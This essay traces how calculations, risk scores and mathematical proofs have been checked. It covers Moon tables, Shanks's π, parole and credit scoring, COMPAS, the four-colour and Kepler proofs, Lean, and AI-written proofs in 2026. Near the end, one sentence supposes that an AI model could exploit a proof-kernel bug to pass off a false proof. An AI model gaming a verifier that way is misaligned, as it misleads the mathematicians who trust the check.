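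Sadler also distrusted the last stage of the Moon calculations, which combined figures that different people had prepared at different times. Comrie therefore asked a retired astronomer, Andrew Crommelin, to calculate the Moon's position independently at 100-day intervals. Each position took an experienced human computer about six hours. Very few of Crommelin's results agreed with the office's. He had misread some of Brown's instructions, looked up wrong values and made many arithmetic slips, and even the results that agreed did so by accident. After many visits to Crommelin's house, Sadler concluded that the office had been right, apart from some very minor queries.

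This check provided reassurance, but it took a lot of work because Sadler had to trace each false alarm to its source. It also tested only whether the office had followed Brown's tables. Brown compared the predictions with observations of stars disappearing behind the Moon to learn whether the tables matched its actual position.

### Checking the cards

A tabulator added whatever was on the cards, so a mistyped figure produced a wrong total and no warning. One defence was a verifying punch, on which a second operator typed the same figures from the original document. The machine signalled if a keystroke did not match the holes already in the card. Maskelyne's pair of computers worked on the same principle. The method caught typing mistakes, but it missed errors in the document itself and digits that both operators misread, such as a smudged 3 that looked like an 8.

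Control totals took less work than retyping the data. A clerk added up the amounts on a batch of documents before anyone punched them, and the tabulator's total for the batch had to match. A census office could similarly check that a district had as many cards as there were people on the enumerators' sheets. But the totals still matched if an operator charged a payment to the wrong account or made two errors that cancelled each other out.

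Comrie disliked the verifying punch and instead had his staff print the contents of the cards and proofread the list. He could perhaps do without the punch because errors could also be found later, by taking the differences between successive values. One Moon card might serve for twenty dates, so a wrong hole would spoil twenty positions, but each would stand out as a separate irregularity in the differences if the error was big enough. Payroll figures do not vary smoothly from one entry to the next, so an office that printed a payroll depended much more on catching mistakes at the punch.

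### How far checking kept up

The almanac had almost no lag between machine calculation and checking. Its first machine-calculated Moon positions were for 1935, and the staff were already checking positions by differencing when Sadler prepared that year's pages. The practice dated from the days of hand calculation, and the staff then found a machine that could do it.

Elsewhere the record was worse. Comrie found several thousand errors in a set of higher mathematical tables by a Japanese compiler, Hayashi. In one evening he listed several hundred mistakes in the War Office's 1935 manual of field astronomy. Brandenburg, a German, offered money for each error in his seven-figure tables, and Comrie was paid for quite a number. Differencing had been routine at the almanac since the 1760s and took little effort by the 1930s, but an author or publisher still had to care enough to do it. Comrie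 fell out with Louis Milne-Thomson, his co-author on a set of four-figure tables, because Milne-Thomson saw no need to spend time finding the last few errors. People had relied on published tables for three centuries, but adequate checking was still not generally routine in the 1930s.

Even repeated proofreading missed errors. Sadler remembers Comrie checking a book of factors. The first reading found about 300 errors, a second, independent reading found another 20, and a third found 5. If every error were equally easy to spot, the first two figures would mean that each reader caught about 93%, and the third reader should have found only one or two. Sadler's numbers are rough, but they fit the pattern in Panko's spreadsheets, where some errors are hard for everybody to spot.

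### Shanks's digits of π

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in north-east England, calculated π by hand in his spare time. He published 530 decimal places in January 1853, 607 that spring and 707 in 1873. His figures were wrong from the 528th place. The mistake dates from the spring of 1853, he carried it into the 1873 value, and nobody noticed it until 1945.

Shanks used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

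π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of a long series, arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, and for 707 places the first one needed 506 terms. Hayes (2014), in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi*, thinks Shanks probably added the positive and negative terms separately, and calculates that each sum would take almost 180,000 digits to write down. He also reconstructs the first error, which is in the term 1/(497 × 5⁴⁹⁷), whose decimal repeats every 210 digits. To extend it beyond 530 places, Shanks only had to copy digits he already had, and he seems to have skipped a zero. Shanks made at least three more mistakes within the next 80 places, all apparently clerical.

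Other people checked Shanks's work, but they stopped before reaching his first error. His old teacher William Rutherford confirmed 440 places, and an independent calculation published in 1854 confirmed 500. Gizmodo reports that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan became suspicious because he counted only 44 sevens in the 607-place value, when chance would give about 61. The value was wrong, but the shortage of sevens was a coincidence. The first 527 digits, which are correct, contain 37 sevens instead of the expected 53 or so. The 80 wrong digits contain the other 7 sevens, close to the expected 8.

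Recalculating would have settled the question, but it meant an enormous amount of work for digits that nobody needed. By the 1940s a desk calculator had brought the cost down to something one determined person might take on. D. F. Ferguson, a British mathematician, used a different formula:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's report appears in *A New Approximation to π* (1947), together with one by two Americans, Levi Smith and John Wrench. He tested his work at nearly every step. The last two terms of his formula add up to arctan(5/99), so he calculated that value separately and compared it with their sum. Whenever he copied out a term of the series for arctan(1/4), he multiplied the copy back, a check that would have caught Shanks's missing zero.

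Ferguson calculated pi to 710 places. Smith and Wrench, using Machin's formula, published 808, and the two values agreed as far as Ferguson's went. Nobody had a second calculation to check the remaining digits, which are wrong from the 723rd onward.

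## Formulas that predict behaviour: parole and credit

Ferguson could show that Shanks was wrong because π has one value and anyone can recalculate it. A parole board can find out whether a prisoner will stay out of trouble only by releasing him and waiting. Illinois handed part of this judgement to a formula in the 1930s. American lenders, who face the same problem with borrowers, began to do so in the late 1950s.

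### Burgess's points

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his method. Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts in their records, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and counted how many men in each category had violated parole. He gave one point to each category with a violation rate below the overall rate, and none to the others. He derived the points from the records, whereas the expert systems of later decades used rules based on specialists' descriptions of their own work.

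Burgess's table for 1,000 of the men shows how violations fell as points rose:

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Overall, 28.5% of these men violated parole. Suppose the rate was 20% among men who had acted alone and 35% among burglars (both figures are invented). A burglar who acted alone would get one point for acting alone, because that rate is below average, and none for being a burglar. If he has 12 points after all 21 facts, his estimated risk is 15.1%. One more point, for any fact, would lower it to 8.8%, because all points count equally.

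Despite the range from 1.5% to 76%, the table helps only a little in deciding who will fail. Predicting that all 1,000 men would succeed would be wrong 285 times. The best use of the table is to predict failure only for men with six points or fewer, because they make up the only two groups in which most men failed. That is still wrong 243 times, or 15% fewer errors. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan measured this improvement for 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that it averaged 16%. The improvements were small because too many prisoners had scores in the middle, where the risk was close to average.

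Burgess had also calculated his violation rates from the same men whose records set the points. When researchers tried such tables on other men, the early results were poor. In 1935 Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on 2,838 who left prison in the next six months. Violation rates had changed steadily with the score in the first group but were erratic in the second. Illinois drew up a larger table in 1938, from men paroled between 1925 and 1935. When Michael Hakeem compared it with 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations were lower than predicted at every score, by about 13% on average. Ohlin found the same with 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944, so the table had gone out of date within a few years.

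Ohlin's remedy was to update the table every year. Parole lasted five years, but the number of men who violated it in their first year was consistently related to the final total, so a board could correct the table without waiting five years. Illinois had been giving its parole board predictions since about the mid-1930s, and by the early 1950s it was using a revised table and adding new results. The lag was therefore roughly 15 to 20 years in the only state that Schuessler found using such tables continuously.

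### Clinicians and formulas

A formula that predicts poorly may still predict better than a person. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared the accuracy of people's forecasts with that of a formula's. The people were often psychologists or psychiatrists, and the outcomes included success in training, recovery from psychosis and a return to crime. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the result that the formula was about equal or superior in all but one of the studies, which numbered 16 to 20 depending on how strictly Meehl selected them. Meehl later accepted that the exception was a tie, because the original researchers had overstated their statistics.

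Burgess's study was among them. Three prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's chances on parole. They were slightly better than his points system at predicting which men would succeed, but much worse at predicting which would fail.

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. It converted the results to a common scale and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference to this pattern, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

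In many of the remaining studies the formula and human judgement did about equally well, which favours the formula in practice because it costs less to use. But these studies compare two predictors, and both can be bad. In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several Illinois prisoners for their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check how 110 of those inmates had done. The hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither was much better than assuming the average for everyone.

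### What lenders wanted from a score

William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded a company in 1956 and sold their first credit-scoring system to a finance company two years later. A credit scorecard works much like Burgess's points, except that some facts count for more than others. The developer compares past customers who repaid with those who did not, and gives points for whatever distinguished the two groups.

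Lenders wanted quick, cheap decisions that did not depend on which loan officer a customer saw. This mattered more as credit cards spread in the 1960s, because issuers received more applications than their staff could read one by one. Lenders also found it easier to defend a decision to a customer with numbers that looked impartial. And if losses were too high, head office had only to raise the cut-off score. According to the trade site BankersOnline, lenders usually give credit to high scorers, refuse low scorers, and use their judgement on those in between.

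A lender can profit from credit scores even if they are wrong about particular people. If it charges enough interest to cover a 5% default rate, it makes money as long as no more than about 5% of borrowers default. It therefore has a strong reason to notice when losses rise, but much less reason to find out whether it is rejecting people who would have repaid.

### A law that required validation

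The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status in lending, and in 1976 Congress added other characteristics, including race and age. Because age helps to predict repayment, Congress still allowed lenders to use it in a scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and did not count old age against an applicant.

Regulation B, which implements the act, has spelled out what this means since 1977. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the developer must compare creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The system must serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts. The developer must validate it with accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it no longer predicts well. Revalidation deals with the problem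 Hakeem found in Illinois.

According to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.2*, the requirement only sets the conditions for using age as a predictive factor. A lender whose system fails the test may keep using it, but the law then treats the system as "judgmental", and the lender may use age only to assess some relevant aspect of creditworthiness. The regulation sets no interval for revalidation, but lenders that buy a system must validate it on their own data once they have some.

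In 2026 the CFPB removed another check, the long-standing "effects test" in Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal if it hit one group harder without adequate justification, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate, so lenders had a reason to compare a score's effects across groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that a final rule of 22 April removed the test on the ground that the act does not recognise liability for effects alone. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These changes do not concern the definition of a sound scoring system.

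The new rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

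Most of the largest American lenders were using credit scores by about the end of the 1970s, so the legal requirement to validate them came at about the same time as general reliance on them. How far actual checking lagged depends on how well lenders carried it out, and even a conscientious lender could check only part of what its formula did.

### The applicants nobody observes

The CFPB suggests two ways to revalidate a score. The lender can calculate how many borrowers in each score range have fallen behind on payments, or it can test whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original validation. Only the first uses outcomes, and it leaves out applicants the lender refused.

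Suppose 1,000 people apply and a lender accepts the 600 with the highest scores. Over the next two years 30 of them default, or 5%. The formula put the risk of the other 400 at 25%, but they might have been no riskier than the people who got loans:

| | The formula was right about the 400 | The 400 were no riskier than the 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults among the 600 accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Defaults there would have been among the 400 | 100 | 20 |
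| Good customers refused | 300 | 380 |

The lender's records are identical in both cases. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 3% (30 defaults) to 43% (430).

If defaults among accepted borrowers rise steadily as scores fall towards the cut-off, it's reasonable to expect them to keep rising below it. But nobody has tested the formula there, and any error can carry over into the next formula, because a developer who builds it from this lender's borrowers will have no examples of low scorers who repaid. Other lenders' records help, but only for rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

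The direct solution is to lend to some low scorers anyway. Of 40 picked at random from the 400, about 10 should default if the formula was right, and about 2 if these applicants were no riskier than the rest. That difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart, and the test would cost the lender perhaps ten bad loans. A parole board can hardly release prisoners at random. A board had already chosen to release all of Burgess's 3,000 men, so his table gave no direct evidence about prisoners who had been refused.

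Even among people who were released, the recorded outcome depended partly on the supervising officer. Of the men with 12 points, 15.1% violated parole, and nearly half of those violators had committed only minor violations. An officer who supervises closely will discover more minor violations than one who does not, so the same conduct can be recorded as a success in one district and a failure in another.

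### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that the developer, Northpointe, kept the calculations secret. Outsiders therefore could not inspect the method, but they could compare the scores with whether defendants reoffended.

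*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept only the pretrial ones, and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or above, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

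| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
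| Share of medium and high scorers who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score.

Northpointe answered with the comparison in the last row. If about the same share of medium and high scorers reoffend in each group, a judge can read the label the same way whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this equality predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration, which requires the groups' reoffending rates to match at every score from 1 to 10. COMPAS approximately met both standards.

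Both sides had calculated correctly, and a better formula would not have satisfied them both. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If a score flagged 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, its false positive rates would differ between the groups. Among 1,000 black defendants, it would flag 306 of the 510 reoffenders. For those 306 to make up 60% of everyone flagged, it would also have to flag 204 of the 490 people who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 42%. Among 1,000 white defendants, it would flag 234 of the 390 reoffenders and 156 of the other 610, a false positive rate of 26%.

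Chouldechova puts the relationship in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or misses every reoffender. Moving the cut-off does not remove the differences in error rates. Chouldechova found that large ones remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

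Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without any cut-off, for scores that are probabilities. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If p differs between two groups, x and y can be the same in both only if y is 0 and x is 1, which means that the scores predict every outcome perfectly. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates the probabilities in her head.

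So the argument was partly about what counts as a correct result. A judge deciding whether to release someone wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended is concerned with how likely he was to get a bad score anyway. ProPublica drew a similar contrast in its answer to Northpointe, between the courts that buy the product and the people it wrongly classifies. More data cannot settle whose concern should come first, because that depends on what the score is for and what happens to people who score badly.

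ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. But the COMPAS formula uses other facts as well, including education and employment, which may account for the gap, so ProPublica's figures do not show that COMPAS rated a black and a white defendant with the same risk differently. Calibration does not show that the score was fair either, because COMPAS was calibrated to arrests. If the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, a calibrated score will reproduce that difference. The score also had a fault by Northpointe's own standard, which got less attention. Among defendants with high scores, 61% of men reoffended, but only 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

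ProPublica's analysis had errors of its own. It matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and nearly 4% of the 400 matches it examined were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a larger mistake. ProPublica had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had been rearrested, but dropped them if they had not. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its case, but it distorted the share of medium and high scorers who reoffended, the measure Northpointe preferred.

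Courts were relying on such scores well before independent testing was common. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk tools in use in the United States. Most had been through only one or two American studies, often by their developers, and Desmarais found no substantial body of research on racial bias. Checking still lagged behind use in 2013, although the calculation was easy. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had counted the errors of a rival score among 532 men on a work-release programme. It wrongly classed 42.7% of the black men and 27.7% of the white men as high risk. Whiteacre urged prisons to make the same count, and ProPublica used his method ten years later.

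## Computer proofs in mathematics

Outcomes eventually show how good a risk score is, at least for the people who were released or got a loan, but a theorem about every possible map has no such outcomes. A counterexample would disprove it, but failing to find one proves nothing, so mathematicians have to check the proof itself. Until the 1970s they did this by reading it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that was too long for anybody to read in full, because a computer had done much of it.

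### The four-colour theorem

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England.

If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and every smaller map could be coloured with four. If this map had a country with three neighbours, you could merge that country into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it. A smallest five-colour map therefore cannot contain such a country, and mathematicians call any arrangement with this property reducible. Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or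 fewer, so if countries with up to three, four and five neighbours were all reducible, no five-colour map could exist.

Alfred Kempe published a proof along these lines in 1879. His argument for countries with five neighbours was wrong, but another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found the error only eleven years later. Appel and Haken replaced that one case with a list of larger arrangements, nearly 1,500 in the final version. They had to show that the list was unavoidable, meaning that any smallest five-colour map would contain at least one of the arrangements, and that every arrangement was reducible.

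They did the first part mostly by hand, working through about 10,000 cases, and used a computer for the second. For each arrangement, the computer went through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and tested whether each could extend to the countries inside, if necessary after swapping some colours outside. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and the whole job took over a thousand hours of computer time.

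Nobody could follow the computer's part of the four-colour proof line by line, but other researchers could write their own programs to check it, and their results agreed. People could in principle read the rest, but it came with more than 400 pages of diagrams on microfiche. In *Four Colours Suffice*, the historian Robin Wilson writes that when Haken's son lectured on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty doubted the computer, while those under forty doubted the hundreds of pages of hand calculation.

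The younger group had a point. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, went through about 40% of the hand-checked part for his master's thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it and several others in a 1989 book. Thomas and three colleagues later tried to read the proof, gave up, and published their own in 1997. Their proof needed only 633 arrangements but still relied on a computer.

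### Does an unread proof count?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the idea of proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means reading it from beginning to end and seeing that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People accepted it because they believed that the machine and the program worked properly, and their evidence for that came from experience, as it does in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable.

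Several philosophers and mathematicians replied in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, so a new way of finding out does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that anyone who does a long multiplication while proving a theorem already trusts their memory and written work. E. R. Swart added that computers are more reliable than people at checking large numbers of tedious cases. The error Schmidt found the following year supported Swart, since it was in the work done by hand. But none of these replies gave a way to check whether a particular program is right. In 1976 the best evidence was that separate programs agreed, which is good evidence only if the programmers did not make the same mistake.

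Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made almost the opposite argument to Tymoczko's in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Their main target was the plan to prove computer programs correct, but their argument rests on how mathematics works. They said a proof becomes reliable because other mathematicians read it, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way, and not because someone could write it out in formal logic, which almost nobody does. A formal proof thousands of lines long is too dull for people to read and discuss in this way, so its users get only a machine's report that it passed. They also argued that people start with an informal idea of what they want, so the step from that idea to a formal statement can never itself be formal.

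Lipton was in Yale's computer science department when Appel and Haken finished their proof. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), he recalls that the mathematicians quickly invited Haken to speak and that the room was full. The social process depends on such interest, but interest does not guarantee careful reading. The error in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, even though the proof was famous.

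### The Kepler conjecture and its twelve referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that reduced the problem to the balls close to one central ball. A computer listed every pattern that a counterexample could form there, and other programs ruled out the patterns one by one, using many inequalities that a computer had also checked.

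The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. They worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Jeffrey Lagarias, one of the referees, wrote that every claim they checked in detail was essentially correct, and that they came away strongly convinced of the approach. However, they could not reliably check every step. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it, without the referees' complete certification. The editors announced that for proofs of this kind they might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine the precautions taken against errors.

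The delay frustrated Hales. In January 2003 he had already announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof, including the computer calculations, in a form that a machine could check.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its central part, the kernel, contains the permitted rules of inference, and the program accepts a statement as a theorem only if the kernel can confirm every step of its proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the kernel of HOL Light, the assistant used for most of the Flyspeck project. It has ten rules of inference, three axioms and only a few hundred lines of code, so specialists can study all of it. Lean, which most mathematicians now prefer, works on the same principle.

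*Lean (proof assistant)* gives a very small example, a proof that if p and q are both true then q and p are both true:

1. The user assumes a proof of "p and q" and names it h.
2. The goal, "q and p", splits into two smaller goals, q and p.
3. For the goal q, the user supplies the right half of h. The kernel confirms that this is a proof of q.
4. For the goal p, the user supplies the left half of h, and the kernel confirms that too.

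If the user mixed up the halves, the kernel would reject the proof because it would have a proof of p where a proof of q belongs. Lean also has a command that searches for the whole proof automatically. The kernel checks any proof the command finds in the same way, so the search method does not have to be trustworthy. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) give this as the reason Lean suits mathematics done with AI.

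Checking a proof takes much less work than discovering one because the kernel doesn't have to choose the steps. If a proof has ten steps and a mathematician could try twenty moves at each one, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, but the kernel follows only the one it receives. Flyspeck took about 20 work-years and produced half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The inequalities, the slowest part, take about 5,000 hours of processor time, or just over two days on a hundred processors.

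### Two formal proofs

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2004 using a proof assistant called Coq. He started from the 1997 proof, which used 633 arrangements. Coq checked the programs as well as the text, so readers had to trust only Coq and no longer the code that went through the colourings.

Flyspeck finished in 2014. Three groups ran all the checks, and Mark Adams, one of the participants, rechecked the main part with a different proof assistant. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in a central estimate of the original proof, and Hales and some of his colleagues published the repair in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The result was still right, but Hales had reorganised the argument around a better way of dividing up space, so the team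 formalised a new proof. Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code.

Mathematicians generally treated the four-colour problem as solved from about 1977. An independent proof followed in 1997 and a formal one in 2004. The 2004 proof is the better marker of an adequate check, because the 1997 proof also depended on programs that nobody had proved correct. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture came in 2014, 16 years after the original proof was announced and eight years after it was published in full. The eight-year figure is the fairer measure of the lag, because many specialists did not accept the proof until full publication. These two theorems were famous, and few people could spend 20 work-years checking a result they already believed, so formal checking of computer proofs in general was still far from routine in 2014. If the lag is measured until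 such checking became routine, it began in 1977 and continued into the 2020s.

### What was proved, exactly?

A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether the statement says what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as:

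∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is harmless because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but typed n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof of a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago, and the report of success would look the same as for the whole theorem.

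An expert can spot either slip in a statement of a line or two. Checking is harder when the statement needs concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right about checking statements, which still depends on people reading carefully.

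### AI-produced proofs in 2026

By 2026 AI models could write both proofs and the Lean code to check them. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in the first, and the other two depended on the same construction.

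About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. That fits the purpose of a proof assistant, whose kernel rejects errors such as a wrong sign. But Buzzard counted about 38 cases out of 290 in which the Lean code did not even state the paper's main theorem, so having code did not always mean that the main result had been checked. In one paper, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture itself, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

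The Riemann hypothesis had a much more thorough check. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the proof consisted of a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

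The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the checks. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined its wording. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these kernels checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

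The volunteers used several kernels because a kernel can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that very few serious ones had been found in Lean before AI models became good at finding them in 2026. A model that can find a bug might also use it to pass off a false proof, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked. Using separately written kernels helps because they are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake, but they would share any flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing a kernel and a proof that the kernel can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) adds that this proof does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program. For that reason, Breitner had AI translate the kernel into another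 language with a different compiler.

On 2 December Anthropic released a Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still have lengths and angles. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on such a space (a well-behaved rule for transforming its points) must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude's proof shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not. The paper is five pages long, which is the reference in the title of Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research", 2026).

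Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three kernels accepted the Lean version. The auditors also traced the definitions and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples by the 1980s on some Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles, so a formal proof about those could have been correct without being new.

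The check took about a day for the Riemann hypothesis, and the paper on the invariant subspace problem came with a formal proof, whereas Flyspeck took eleven years. The difference arose because AI had made writing formal proofs much less work. Running the checks still takes some effort. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

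### Who reads the rest

About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI said it welcomed review by mathematicians, but some did not want to do it. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, quotes a group of professional mathematicians who objected that nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair a proof. Checking one proof by Hales exhausted twelve referees, so volunteers cannot be expected to read 400 manuscripts closely.

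AI models can do some of the reading. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the same hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that a specialist had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. This was impressively fast, but it does not show how many errors the models miss. They may also do worse on proofs written by AI, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

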